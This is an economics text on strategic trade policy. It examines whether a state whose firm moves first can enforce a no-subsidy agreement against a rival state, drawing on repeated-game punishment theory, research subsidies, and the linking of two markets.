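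But even when the other state does change its behaviour, a breaker can gain from reversion, as a state with much lower costs does in a simultaneous-move market. A threat of renewed subsidies can therefore enforce an agreement only if the breaker ends up worse off, and knowing whether the punisher has a dominant strategy is not enough to establish that.

The one-sided punishment that survives renegotiation in a simultaneous-move market is also hard to sustain here, because a leading state that subsidised for a round would hurt itself as well as its rival.

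The no-subsidy agreement is therefore a poor bargain for the following state. In the simultaneous-move market, each state gives up a subsidy in return for the other doing the same. Here the following state gives up a subsidy worth 3 a round and gets nothing in return, because the leading state's best subsidy is already zero. The leading state could respond to a breach only if the agreement had committed it to something else it could withdraw, such as restraint in another market where the firms' roles are reversed. Balboa and colleagues propose this remedy.

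When the subsidies return, the following firm's profit rises from 9 to 36, and its government gains too, even after paying out 24. Both therefore favor the subsidies, whereas in the simultaneous-move market a government that keeps the agreement has to disappoint its own exporter. Anyone in the following state who wanted to keep the agreement could argue only on behalf of taxpayers.

Without a no-subsidy agreement, the leading state loses 10 a round, so it has a strong reason to campaign for one. Balboa and colleagues expect that a government whose firms often move first will praise free trade at home, refuse to subsidise its own firms, and try without much success to stop foreign governments from subsidising theirs. Such a government may sincerely believe in free trade, but it would behave the same way if it cared only about its own income. Other governments therefore can't learn much from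 its restraint about whether it would ever make a sacrifice for the agreement.

### Complementary goods and price competition

The conflict depends on the goods being substitutes. If buyers use the goods together, as they do cameras and lenses, more output of one raises demand for the other. The leading state still pays nothing and the following state still subsidises, but the leading firm now benefits from its rival's extra output. Suppose that, in the running example, each unit of one good raises the price of the other by 0.5. The following state's best subsidy is then 1.17, which raises its payoff from 66.31 to 66.65 and the leading state's from 64.29 to 66.82. Both states gain from the subsidy, the leading state more so, and neither wants the agreement.

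*Market Structure and the Demand for Free Trade the Price Version* (Balboa, 2012) analyzes the case in which firms set prices instead of quantities. The leading state again does nothing, for the same reason. The following state taxes its exports, which leads both firms to charge more.

When firms compete on price and their goods are substitutes, the following state's tax raises prices and both states gain. In the example with a similarity of 0.5, the following state's best tax is 0.58 per unit. It raises the leading state's payoff from 21.43 to 22.27 and the following state's from 22.10 to 22.22, so the leading state has no reason to ask its rival to stop. When the goods are complements, the following firm's higher price also drives away the leading firm's customers. The leading state then wants free trade, the following state does not, and the leading state again has no threat to make. The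 problem can therefore arise under price competition as well as quantity competition, but only when the rival's policy hurts the leading state.

The leading state's best choice also remains zero in Balboa's price model when raising taxes has a social cost for one of the governments. If the cost falls on the following state, that state sets a lower tax, which shrinks towards zero as the cost grows. This is a fairly mild test, because Balboa assumes that the cost rises with the square of the tax rate. The cost is therefore negligible for very small taxes and gives a government already at zero no reason to change its rate.

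### Why a firm might decline to lead

When firms choose quantities of similar goods without subsidies, moving first is an advantage, as economists usually expect. Balboa and colleagues found that government subsidies completely reverse the order of preference.

| | Leading | Moving at the same time | Following |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidies: firm and state | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| Subsidies: state | 8 | 11.52 | 12 |
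| Subsidies: firm | 8 | 23.04 | 36 |

They therefore asked what a firm would do if it could choose whether to lead. In their version, the firm decides once and for all when to introduce its product, before the governments set their subsidies. If it leads, the following state will subsidise, no agreement will hold, and the firm will earn 8 a round. If it moves at the same time as its rival, the two governments can enforce a no-subsidy agreement with trigger strategies, and the firm will earn 16, so it declines to lead. It would be better off declining even if the governments failed to reach an agreement, since it would earn 23.04 in a subsidy war between equals.

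Both states also do better when the firm declines. The leading state gets 16 instead of 8, and the following state gets 16 instead of 12. But the following firm's profit falls from 36 to 16, and the buyers' surplus falls from 50 to 32.

With complementary goods the firm also declines to lead, but the governments keep subsidising because they both prefer to. Under price competition, a firm selling a substitute chooses to lead because its rival's government will tax the rival's exports, leaving the leading firm with the higher profit. A firm selling a complement declines to lead, and the governments keep free trade.

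If firms choose quantities and can freely give up the lead, the enforcement problem may therefore never arise. It does arise when a firm cannot give up the lead, for instance because it has already made the investment that put it in front. A firm that gives up the lead must also keep to that decision. Once the governments have agreed to pay no subsidies, it would earn 18 instead of 16 by going first. But if the following state responded by subsidising from the next round on, the firm would earn 8 a round instead of 16. Seizing the lead would be worthwhile only if the firm's discount factor were below 0.2, so a reasonably patient firm would not do it.

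## When the zero-subsidy result holds and when it fails

The leading state's best subsidy is zero if both governments set their subsidies at the same time, before either firm acts, and if each cares only about its firm's profit minus the subsidy. Changing one of these assumptions can give the leading state a reason to subsidise. But renewed subsidies can enforce a no-subsidy agreement only if they leave the following state with less than the 9 it gets by keeping the agreement.

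### The order in which governments act

Hamada solved the subsidy game for several orders of moves, assuming that each player sees what earlier players have done. His formulas give these results in the running example:

| Firms | Governments | Subsidies | Payoffs | Payoffs without subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | State A, then state B | A 4, B 2 | A 12, B 8 | A 16, B 16 |
| One leads | Leading state, then following state | Leading 1.5, following 3 | Leading 9, following 6.75 | Leading 18, following 9 |
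| One leads | Following state, then leading state | Leading 0, following 4 | Leading 8, following 12 | Leading 18, following 9 |
| One leads | Each just before its own firm, leading side first | None | Leading 18, following 9 | Leading 18, following 9 |

When the firms move simultaneously, state A subsidises heavily because this makes state B subsidise less. Each unit added to A's subsidy lowers B's best reply by a quarter of a unit, so A pays 4 and B pays 2, whereas each would pay 2.4 if the governments moved together. Both still do worse than under an agreement, which is easier to enforce in this case. State A can't gain from cheating even for one round, because B sees the subsidy and responds before the firms produce, leaving A with at most 12. State B can cheat and collect 18, but then gets only 8 in every later round. It keeps the agreement if its discount factor is at least 0.2, compared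 with 0.31 when the governments move together.

In a sequential-move market, the leading state also has a reason to subsidise if it can act before the following state. Its subsidy still gives its firm no advantage the firm doesn't already have, but it now influences the other government. A larger output by the leading firm leaves the following firm less to gain, so each unit of subsidy from the leading state lowers the following state's best subsidy by two thirds of a unit. If the leading state pays 1.5, the following state pays 3 instead of 4, and the leading state gets 9 instead of the 8 it would get by paying nothing.

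The leading state gains only 1, but the following state's payoff falls from 12 to 6.75, so reversion now punishes the following state. If the following state breaks the agreement, it gets 12 instead of 9 for one round and 6.75 in every later round. Its critical discount factor is 3/5.25, or about 0.57. The leading state has no reason to cheat, since the most it could get by cheating is 9. A single round of renewed subsidies would not be enough to deter cheating, because it would lower the following state's payoff by 2.25, less than the 3 gained by cheating. Two rounds would be enough at a discount factor of about 0.76 or more.

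There are three reasons to doubt that a leading state could rely on this threat:

- **The leading state would want to withdraw its subsidy.** Once the following state has settled on 3, the leading state could raise its payoff from 9 to 10.125 by cancelling its own subsidy. If the following state expects that, it will pay 4 after all.
- **The following state would not choose to wait.** It gets 12 if it sets its subsidy before the leading state or at the same time, and 6.75 if it goes later.
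- **The leading state would want to forgive.** It gets 9 in each round of the subsidy war and 18 under the agreement, so it loses even more by carrying out the threat than either state does in a simultaneous-move market.

Hamada takes the order of moves as given. He suggests that governments of developed countries may set their subsidies first because they can carry out trade policy better, and that having the leading industry may speed up a government's decisions. But he also notes that a government may act early to help an infant industry. The following state would then move first, and the leading state could not punish it. The leading state's best subsidy is zero whatever the other government has done, so the following state pays 4 and gets 12, as it does when the two governments move at the same time.

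Neither government subsidises, and so they need no agreement, if each acts just before its own firm and the leading side goes first. By the time the following government sets its subsidy, the leading firm has already committed to 6 units, and no subsidy can make it produce less. The following firm's best reply is 3 units, which is also the best output for its government. A subsidy of 4 would raise that output to 5 and cut the government's payoff from 9 to 5.

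### Whether a government can commit in time

The following state therefore gains from a subsidy only if it can commit to the subsidy before the leading firm commits to its output. Suppose it announces a subsidy of 4, and the leading firm responds by producing only 4 units. If the following state could cancel the subsidy before its own firm produced, it would, because its firm would then produce 4 units at a margin of 4, giving the state 16 instead of 12. A leading firm that expects the cancellation will ignore the announcement and produce 6 units.

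Neary and Leahy (2000), in *Strategic Trade and Industrial Policy Towards Dynamic Oligopolies*, derive a general version of this point for one active government and two firms that compete over many periods. The government's best subsidies are all zero if its firm can commit to its actions as well as the government can. The leading firm can do this but the following firm cannot, so the following firm's government can help it by acting early enough.

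In *Learning by Doing, Precommitment and Infant-Industry Promotion*, Leahy and Neary (1999) think a government can realistically set a subsidy for the weeks or months in which firms decide how much to produce, but cannot commit to subsidies a few years ahead. If they are right, the following state can influence a leading firm that commits its output a few months early. It would find it harder to deter a leading firm from building a plant that will run for years, because it would have to promise subsidies over the same years. The leading state's enforcement problem should therefore be milder where the lead comes from long-lived investment, at least until the firm has to decide whether to expand or replace its plant.

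Leahy and Neary's own model shows how much it matters whether governments can commit far ahead. Firms choose output simultaneously in each of two periods, and a firm that produces more in the first period has lower costs in the second. A government's best subsidy is usually larger for a firm with lower costs. A firm that expects a subsidy in the second period therefore produces too much in the first, partly to increase that subsidy. The government discourages this by paying less in the first period.

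Suppose that in the running example only the home firm learns, the foreign government pays no subsidy, and nobody discounts the future. Without learning, the best first-period subsidy is 3. If each unit produced in the first period lowers the second-period unit cost by 0.2, the best subsidy rises to 3.75 when the government and both firms can commit to their second-period choices, and falls to 2.25 when none of them can. If the reduction is 0.5, the best first-period subsidy without commitment is zero, and with faster learning the government taxes exports instead.

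The second-period subsidy still follows the usual formula, so the government still has a reason to subsidise, and reversion remains a credible threat when firms choose output simultaneously. The leading state has no such reason, so it could threaten the following state only by committing in advance to a subsidy that it will not want to pay. Leahy and Neary doubt that governments can make such commitments over several years.

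Learning may also make a state less interested in an agreement. Leahy and Neary find that when both governments subsidise, a state can do better than under free trade if its firm starts with lower costs and learns faster. In one of their calculations, this happens when the rival's initial disadvantage is only 10 per cent.

### When the leading state values more than profit

A government may value its firm's success for reasons other than profit, such as jobs or national security. Brander assumes instead that governments maximise national income. He notes that people in political debate also call trade policy "strategic" when it has military implications or supports an industry they consider important, but he sets these meanings aside.

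Suppose the leading state values each unit of its firm's profit at 1 + *m* units of public money. What the firm receives and what the treasury pays then no longer cancel. For each unit added to the subsidy rate *s*₁, the state counts a net gain of *m* × *q*₁, where *q*₁ is its firm's output, and still loses *s*₁ on the extra unit that the firm produces in response. The best subsidy balances the two:

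*s*₁ = *m* × *q*₁.

This is positive whenever *m* is. The table shows the results if the following state still values profit and public money equally.

| *m* | Subsidies (leading, following) | Following state's payoff in the subsidy war | Following state's critical discount factor | Leading state's critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 4 | 12 | none | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.46, 3.69 | 10.22 | none | 0.02 |
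| 0.2 | 1.09, 3.27 | 8.03 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 2, 2.67 | 5.33 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 3.43, 1.71 | 2.20 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 6, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | none |

Once *m* exceeds about 0.16, the following state gets less than 9 in the subsidy war, so ordinary reversion punishes it. The leading state doesn't need to move first or bluff, because it now wants to subsidise for its own reasons. It also gives something up under the agreement, so it too must be patient enough to comply. If *m* rises above about 0.44, the leading state prefers the subsidy war to the agreement. Reversion can therefore enforce the agreement only if the leading state cares about its firm enough to subsidise it, but not so much that it would rather keep subsidising.

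A leading state that cares about jobs may value each unit its firm produces at *v*, in addition to the profit. Its best subsidy is then exactly *v*, whatever the following state pays. Reversion punishes the following state if *v* is above about 0.8. At *v* = 1.5, the subsidies are again 1.5 and 3, and the following state's critical discount factor is 0.57. The leading state still has a dominant strategy, but that strategy is now to subsidise, so it can enforce the agreement.

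The threat fails if the following state cares about its own firm in the same way. Suppose both governments value a unit of profit at 1.1 units of public money. The following state then subsidises much more, and the leading firm's output falls to 2.7 units. By its own valuation, the following state gets 15.6 in the subsidy war and 9.9 under the agreement, so it gains more from breaking the agreement than before. If both governments value profit at about 1.17, the subsidies drive the leading firm out of the market. The leading state can therefore enforce the agreement by reversion only if it values its firm's success distinctly more than the following state values its own firm's. If both governments consider the industry vital, as they might in a contest over security, the leading state's position gets worse.

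The effect on the leading state is the opposite when raising a unit of revenue costs the economy more than one unit, because even the first small subsidy then costs the state more than its firm gains. Zero remains its best choice among non-negative subsidies, whatever the following state does. If it may also tax exports, it will want to, because the revenue reduces its need for other taxes. The tax would make its firm produce less, which would help the following firm, so the tax cannot serve as a punishment. Brander shows that the same calculation applies to a government that gives less weight to shareholders than to taxpayers.

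The following state's incentive to subsidise also shrinks as revenue becomes more costly to raise, but it persists at higher costs than in a simultaneous-move market, where it ends when a unit of revenue costs 4/3. Above that cost, Leahy and Neary find that the best policy in such a market is a tax. The following state's threshold is 1.5 because its subsidy has a stronger effect on the rival's output, so it still has a reason to subsidise over most of the range of 1.17 to 1.56 that Brander cites. At a cost of 1.2, it pays a subsidy of 1.33 per unit, which raises its payoff from 9 to 9.6 and cuts the leading state's from 18 to 14.2. The leading state loses less than it would if public money were cheap, but it still cannot punish the following state.

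Costly public money also weakens both ways the leading state might regain its threat. Setting its subsidy first lets it use reversion to punish the following state only if raising a unit of revenue costs it less than about 1.1, and even the lowest estimate Brander cites is higher. If it puts extra value on profit, its threat depends on the ratio of that value to the cost of public money. A state that pays 1.17 to raise a unit of revenue would have to value a unit of profit at about 1.36 before its subsidies could punish a following state whose funds cost nothing extra. That is a high value to justify by ordinary concerns about employment, though perhaps not for an industry that a government regards as essential to its defence.

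### Research subsidies

Governments also subsidise research, which can lower a firm's costs and so increase its exports. Yang (2020), in *Strategic Trade Policies under International Process R&D Competition*, studied research subsidies because the World Trade Organization allows them, unlike direct export subsidies. In Yang's model, a firm spends *d*² on research to cut its unit cost by *d*, and its government pays a subsidy on each unit of *d*. The leading firm commits to its research and output before the following firm chooses either.

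The leading state's best subsidy is zero, for the same reason as with export subsidies, and the following state usually subsidises. Yang concludes, as Balboa and colleagues did for export subsidies, that the leading state cannot enforce free trade by threatening to return to subsidies.

We can put numbers on this by using Yang's formulas with *a* − *c* = 12 and a similarity of 0.5 between the goods:

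| | Leading | Moving at the same time | Following |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidies: firm and state | 27.43 | 27.00 | 24.49 |
| Research subsidies: state | 26.73 | 26.48 | 24.62 |
| Research subsidies: firm | 26.73 | 28.35 | 26.64 |

The two states still disagree about subsidies when one firm leads. The following state gains 0.13 from its subsidy, and the leading state loses 0.70. When the firms move at the same time, both states do better without subsidies, and a trigger strategy can enforce the no-subsidy agreement. If the goods are complements, both states prefer subsidies whether or not one firm leads. Yang's results on these points match those for export subsidies, except when the goods are very close substitutes or very close complements.

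The best position does change with the type of subsidy. For substitute goods, a state prefers to have the following firm under export subsidies but, as the table shows, the leading firm under research subsidies. The firm itself earns most by following under export subsidies, but by moving at the same time as its rival under research subsidies. For complements, the leading state's position is better under export subsidies, and the following state's is better under research subsidies.

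The lead survives the following state's subsidy because research makes the lead more valuable. At a similarity of 0.5 and without subsidies, the leading firm earns 2.94 more than the following firm with research, and 0.92 more without it. A firm that expects to sell more gains more from lowering its unit cost, so the leading firm does more research, which raises its output further. The leading state is therefore better placed in a conflict over research subsidies than in one over export subsidies, even though it is equally unable to punish in both.

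Yang expects, without working it out, that a firm would still decline to lead if it had the choice, at least when the goods aren't too similar. The formulas support this at a similarity of 0.5, where a firm that declines earns 27.00 under an enforceable agreement and a firm that leads earns 26.73 because its rival's government subsidises. But above a similarity of about 0.84, the firm earns more by leading. Yang excludes only goods with a similarity above 0.9, so the prediction fails between about 0.84 and 0.9. In that range, the firm would keep the lead and its government's enforcement problem would remain.

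Yang also reports that the following state may tax research instead of subsidising it when the goods are very close substitutes or complements. This exception seems to come from using the formulas where they no longer apply. For substitutes with a similarity between about 0.93 and 0.95, the formulas give the following firm a negative output. Beyond 0.95, for both substitutes and complements, they give the subsidy that makes the following state worst off instead of best off. We therefore can't use the model to predict what would happen with the identical goods of the running example.

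The zero-subsidy result also depends on which decisions the firm makes before its rival. Yang's leading firm commits to its research and output together, but a firm that invests first may still have to choose its output at the same time as its rival. Neary and Leahy examine such a firm, which invests in research or capacity. It invests too much because lower costs will make its rival produce less. When only one government intervenes, its best policy is usually to tax the investment and subsidise exports, which shifts the same profit without the wasteful investment.

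A state whose firm leads only in research therefore still has a reason to subsidise exports. It can threaten to resume those subsidies if its rival breaks a no-subsidy agreement, and the threat works as it does in any simultaneous-move market. The exception is when research has lowered the firm's costs so far that its government prefers a subsidy war to the agreement.

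## Whether the leading state can punish at a cost to itself

Balboa and colleagues conclude that the leading state has no credible way to enforce the agreement within a single market, because its best subsidy is zero in every round. But a government may accept a loss today to avoid a larger one later.

### Why a dominant strategy does not settle the question

In the simultaneous-move market, for example, subsidising is the dominant strategy, yet trigger strategies can lead both governments to abstain in every round.

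If a government can be willing to withhold a subsidy that would be profitable today in order to avoid later losses, it can also be willing to pay one that loses money today for the same reason. So the fact that punishing is a dominated choice in a single round doesn't prove that the leading state's threat is empty. If single-round dominance were enough to prove that, it would also prove that no agreement is possible in the simultaneous-move market.

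States need no persuading to carry out reversion, but a costly punishment works only if a punisher who backs out ends up worse off. The leading state does have something to lose, since its payoff falls from 18 a round to 8 if the agreement collapses.

### What the theory of repeated games allows

Game theorists usually call a threat credible if it is part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, every player has a complete plan, and no player would gain by being the only one to depart from theirs, whatever has happened so far. Threats to revert to a one-round equilibrium are credible in this sense, but so are threats of many other punishments.

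Fudenberg and Maskin pointed out that Friedman's theorem, which relies on reversion, cannot show that two firms setting quantities would keep producing the outputs of a leader and a follower. In the running example, the follower would earn 9 from that arrangement and 16 if both firms went back to moving simultaneously, so it would prefer reversion to the arrangement. The leading state's problem is closely similar, because the following state gets 9 under the agreement and 12 without it.

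A harsher punishment could close the gap, but someone has to make the punisher carry it out. One approach is to threaten a reluctant punisher with a second punishment, threaten anyone who refuses to carry out the second with a third, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which punishing hurts the punisher more than the offender, so each punishment in the chain has to last longer than the one before. This approach fails when players discount the future, because distant rounds count for so little that even an endless punishment has limited severity.

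The solution is to restart a punishment instead of escalating it. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, studied plans with one normal path of play and one punishment path for each player. If a player departs from any path, including its own punishment, its punishment starts from the beginning. Abreu called the set of punishments a penal code. He proved that if any subgame-perfect equilibrium can sustain a path of play, a plan of this kind can too.

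Ray (2006), in *Repeated Games*, gives an example of Abreu's in which two firms each choose low, medium or high output. Each earns 10 if both choose low and 7 if both choose medium, which is the one-round equilibrium. A firm that chooses medium while its rival chooses low earns 15. The threat of permanent reversion to medium output keeps both firms at low output only if their discount factor is at least 5/8.

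A punishment that also hurts the punisher works for discount factors down to 8/15. The offender must produce the low output from then on while its rival produces the high one, so the offender earns nothing and the rival earns 7 each round. The rival could earn 15 in any round by switching to medium, so it gives up 8 by punishing. It keeps punishing because switching would make it the offender, and it would then earn nothing from the next round on.

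As Ray states it, Abreu's theorem requires that the ranges of choices be closed and bounded, that payoffs have no jumps, and that the one-round game have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The subsidy game meets these conditions if subsidies have an upper limit. The theorem also assumes that players choose simultaneously within each round. Mailath, Nocke and White (2017), in *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, show by example that when players move in sequence, a punishment may have to depend on more than who committed the breach.

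In each round of the subsidy game, the governments move simultaneously and the firms move after them. If punishments depend only on past subsidies, a firm's output has no effect on later rounds, so the firm still does best to maximise its current profit, as the one-round model assumes.

Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem describes the payoffs such plans can sustain. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff its opponent can hold it to when the player responds as well as it can. With two players, any feasible pair of payoffs in which each gets more than its minimax payoff can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided the game has no known end, the players can see each other's past choices, and their discount factors are close enough to 1. The theorem is stated for players with a finite number of choices, which governments would have if they set capped subsidies in whole cents.

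In the example, the leading state can hold the following state's payoff to zero by paying a subsidy of 6, and the following state can do the same to the leading state by paying 12. The agreement gives the leading state 18 and the following state 9, both above zero, so the theorem covers it even though the following state prefers the subsidy war.

In the extreme punishment used in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, the players hold each other to their minimax payoffs for a fixed number of rounds and then return to normal. If either refuses, the punishment starts again. In the example, the two states would pay 6 and 12, the price would fall to 3 below unit cost, and they would lose 18 and 27 in that round. One such round is enough to enforce the agreement if the discount factor is at least 0.75. Governments seem unlikely to do this, but much milder punishments also work.

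### What a punishing subsidy costs each side

Balboa and colleagues' formulas show why the leading state can punish cheaply. In the subsidy war, where the following state pays 4, a subsidy of *s* costs the leading state *s*²/2, as before, but costs the following state 4*s* − *s*²/4 if that state leaves its own rate unchanged. When *s* is small, the following state's loss is about 4*s*, which is much larger than the leading state's cost. A subsidy of 0.1 costs the leading state 0.005 and the following state about 0.4, roughly 80 times as much.

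Suppose the leading state pays a small subsidy *s*. Its firm produces *s* more units, the following firm produces *s*/2 fewer, and the price falls by *s*/2. The following firm was selling 6 units at 2 above cost, so its country loses 3*s* from the lower price and *s* from the lost sales. The leading state loses 2*s* from the lower price on its firm's original 4 units but earns 2*s* on the extra units. These cancel, so its net loss is only *s*²/2, which is small.

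A small subsidy costs the leading state little for the same reason that it gains nothing from one. At a subsidy of 1.5, the leading state loses 1.125 and its rival loses about 5.4, a ratio of about 1 to 5. This advantage shrinks as the subsidy grows.

### An agreement the leading state can enforce

These costs make it possible to build an equilibrium for the original game, in which the two governments set their subsidies at the same time. The plan has three phases, with the leading state's figure first in each pair:

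| Phase | When it applies | Subsidies | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | From the start, until the following state subsidises | 0, 0 | 18, 9 |
| Punishment | From the round after a breach, for as long as the leading state pays its subsidy | 1.5, 3 | 9, 6.75 |
| Collapse | For good, once the leading state fails to punish | 0, 4 | 8, 12 |

The punishing subsidies are the same as when the leading state sets its rate first, but here the following state pays 3 only because it expects the leading state to pay 1.5. As in that game, the leading state could raise its payoff from 9 to 10.125 by dropping its subsidy.

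It would gain 1.125 from doing so, but the agreement would then collapse for good and it would get 8 instead of 9 in every later round. It therefore keeps punishing if

1.125 ≤ δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ 9/17 ≈ 0.53.

The following state gains nothing by departing from the punishment, since 3 is its best reply to 1.5. If it breached the agreement, it would receive 12 for one round and 6.75 in each later round, as it would when the leading state sets its rate first. Its critical discount factor is therefore again 4/7, or about 0.57.

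The leading state has no reason to break the agreement, because a subsidy would reduce its payoff of 18. Once the agreement has collapsed, both governments play the one-round equilibrium, so neither gains by changing its subsidy. The plan therefore holds if both governments have discount factors of at least 4/7. That is stricter than the 0.31 required for reversion in the simultaneous-move market, but a government that can respond within a year or two should still meet it easily.

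Balboa and colleagues' claim therefore holds for reversion but not for every form of punishment. The leading state can enforce the agreement in a single market, even if it values its firm only for profit and does not set its subsidy first.

This also affects their prediction that a firm would decline to lead, because they assumed that no agreement would hold if it did. If the governments can enforce the agreement when one firm leads, that firm earns 18, compared with 16 when the firms move at the same time, so it would rather lead.

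The size of the punishing subsidy matters. The next table replaces 1.5 with other rates and lets the following state make its best reply.

| Leading state's punishing subsidy | Following state's subsidy | Payoffs during punishment | Discount factor needed to punish | Discount factor needed to keep the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 8.89, 8.33 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 9, 6.75 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
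| 2 | 2.67 | 8.89, 5.33 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 2.5 | 2.33 | 8.56, 4.08 | 0.85 | 0.38 |

A larger subsidy deters the following state more but is harder for the leading state to sustain. The best rate is slightly above 1.5, which lowers the discount factor both governments need to about 0.55. At a rate of 3 or more, the leading state would do at least as well by letting the agreement collapse, however patient it was.

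### Why a short punishment works better

In the three-phase plan, the leading state gets only 1 more per round by punishing than by giving up. It would have a much stronger reason to punish if doing so restored the agreement, which is worth 10 more per round to it than a collapse. Abreu's *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) found that the best symmetric punishments in an oligopoly have this "stick-and-carrot" form, in which a harsh phase leads back to cooperation.

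Suppose that after a breach the leading state pays a subsidy of 3 for one round while the following state pays nothing, and then both return to the agreement. In that round the leading state gets 13.5 and the following state gets 2.25. If the following state subsidises again during the punishment, the punishment starts over in the next round. If the leading state fails to pay its subsidy, the agreement collapses for good, as before.

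The following state gains 3 from a breach and then loses 6.75 in the next round, so its critical discount factor is 4/9, or about 0.44. If it refused the punishment, it would gain only 0.75 and lose another 6.75 a round later. The leading state loses 4.5 by punishing but protects 10 in every later round, so it needs a discount factor of only about 0.31. The agreement is therefore easier to enforce than in the three-phase plan, and a single breach does not end it.

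The difference is larger when the goods are less alike. At a similarity of 0.5, the permanent punishment works only if the leading state's subsidy is between about 0.084 and 0.091 and both governments have discount factors of roughly 0.965 or more. The following state barely reduces its own subsidy in response, so the leading state gets almost nothing back for punishing. Under a one-round punishment with a subsidy of 0.5, the leading state loses 0.07 and the following state loses 0.67, compared with a gain of 0.11 from a breach. This punishment enforces the agreement at any discount factor above about 0.17.

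So the case for costly punishment depends mainly on whether the leading state expects punishment to restore an agreement it values, and not on the particular numbers in the three-phase plan.

### Who has to pay for the punishment

The model treats a government as a single decision-maker that compares today's loss with later gains. In practice, a legislature may have to approve the subsidy, knowing that the country will lose money in that round. In the one-round punishment, the treasury pays 27 to a firm whose profit rises from 18 to 40.5. The country loses only 4.5, but a legislator who opposes the payment can fairly call it a large gift to a company that was already doing well.

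The firm will support the subsidy, which may help to get it approved. But the firm would also gain from an undeserved punishment, so it has a reason to accuse its rival of cheating. The legislature would have to judge those accusations without relying much on the firm, even though the firm probably knows the market best.

Different legislators may also consider each round's budget, and the later benefits may go to their successors. A government that gives little weight to what happens after the next election may well have a discount factor too low for it to punish, even if punishing would benefit the country over a longer period. A government could reduce this problem by passing a law that makes the subsidy automatic after a breach, though a later legislature could repeal it.

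Distorting taxes also raise the cost of punishing, so it is no longer second-order. If raising a unit of revenue costs the leading state 1.17 units, the low end of the range that Brander cites, the permanent punishment fails because the leading state would get about 7.5 a round by punishing and 8 by letting the agreement collapse.

Costly public money makes the one-round punishment considerably less attractive but does not rule it out. If a unit of public money costs 1.17, the punishment costs the leading state about 9.1 instead of 4.5, and the discount factor the state needs rises from 0.31 to 0.48. At 1.56, the top of Brander's range, the punishment costs about 19.6 and the required discount factor is 0.66. These figures assume that the leading state may subsidise its exports but not tax them.

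### Whether both governments would expect the punishment

A more serious difficulty is that both governments need the same expectations about what will follow a breach. The following state must expect to be punished if it breaches, and the leading state must expect that backing down will end the agreement. The game gives them no particular reason to hold these beliefs. If both expect subsidies of 0 and 4 in every round whatever happens, that is also an equilibrium at every discount factor.

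Ray calls this the problem of too many equilibria. A theory meant to explain why players cooperate also "explains" outcomes worse for them than the one-round equilibrium. Showing that an agreement can be an equilibrium is therefore much weaker than predicting that governments will reach it.

Choosing between equilibria is especially difficult here because the governments prefer different ones. In the simultaneous-move market, both prefer the agreement to the war, so they have a common interest in expecting cooperation. In the sequential-move market, the following state gets 12 if nobody believes the leading state will punish and 9 if everybody does. The following state therefore has good reason to say that it does not believe the threat, and to test it by subsidising.

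Another country has no reason to sign the agreement unless it expects punishment for staying out. The leading state would have to threaten to subsidise against a country that had promised nothing. This looks more like coercion than enforcing a bargain, and other governments might see it that way too.

The leading state's motive to punish is similarly fragile. It accepts the cost because it believes that one failure to punish would end the agreement for good. If the following state would still fear punishment after such a failure, the leading state could save its money this time and punish the next breach instead. But a leading state that reasons this way will postpone punishment at every breach, and the following state will eventually notice.

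A government could make the necessary beliefs more likely by announcing the punishment in advance, writing it into the agreement, and carrying it out promptly after a small breach, but the other side might still not believe the threat. Costly punishment is a less reliable basis for an agreement than reversion because each side has to trust that the other understands the plan and expects it to be followed. In the simultaneous-move market, a government can at least assume that its rival will resume subsidies out of self-interest.

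### Whether the punishment would survive an apology

The states could also renegotiate either punishment, since both would get less under it than the 18 and 9 they would get by forgiving the breach.

If the states can only subsidise, no punishment passes Farrell and Maskin's basic test while preserving payoffs of 18 and 9. The leading state must get at least 18 while it punishes, or it would rather forgive. But it gets 18 only when neither state subsidises, and then the other state isn't punished.

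Balboa and colleagues' model also allows export taxes, which can make punishment worthwhile for the leading state. Suppose that for one round after a breach, the following state taxes its own exports at 1 per unit while the leading state subsidises its exports at 2. The leading state gets 19.125, more than it would get by forgiving the breach. The following state gets 2.8125. If it refused to impose the tax and made its best reply instead, it would still get only 5.33.

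The leading state could still raise its payoff by 2 by taking the benefit of its rival's tax without paying its own subsidy. The plan can deter this by letting the following state subsidise at 4 for one round while the leading state pays nothing. The leading state would lose 10 in that round, and both would then return to the agreement. All these incentives hold if both governments' discount factors are at least about 0.49, so this version survives renegotiation.

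This is politically difficult because a government that has just broken the agreement to help its exporter would have to tax that exporter instead, cutting the firm's profit from 9 under the agreement to about 1.6. The tax benefits the leading state by leaving more of the market to the leading state's own firm, so it works as a payment from the offender to the injured state. Without some such payment, the leading state always has a reason to forgive.

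## Linking markets and paying for restraint

The leading state's subsidies are a poor threat in the market where its firm moves first. But the two states usually deal with each other elsewhere, where the leading state may be able to withdraw something its rival values. It could resume subsidies in another market, stop a payment, impose a tariff or withhold a good its rival needs, such as chips or critical minerals.

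### Two markets with the roles reversed

Balboa and colleagues propose that the governments add a second market to the agreement, one where firm B leads and firm A follows. Suppose this market is otherwise identical to the running example. Each state promises not to subsidise in either market. If one breaks the promise anywhere, the other starts subsidising in the market where its own firm follows.

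| | Where its firm leads | Where its firm follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states keep the agreement | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| The round in which it cheats | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Each later round | 8 | 12 | 20 |

A state that cheats gains 3 once and then loses 7 in every later round, so its critical discount factor is 3/10. This is almost the same as the 0.31 in a simultaneous-move market. Balboa and colleagues prove that, for any pair of substitute goods in their linear model, the leader's and follower's combined payoff is higher without subsidies. When the goods' similarity is 0.5, the critical discount factor is only about 0.13.

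The threat is credible because the punisher profits from carrying it out. Subsidising in the market where its firm is the follower brings it 12 instead of 9, so it does not have to accept a loss and rely on its rival to understand the reason for it.

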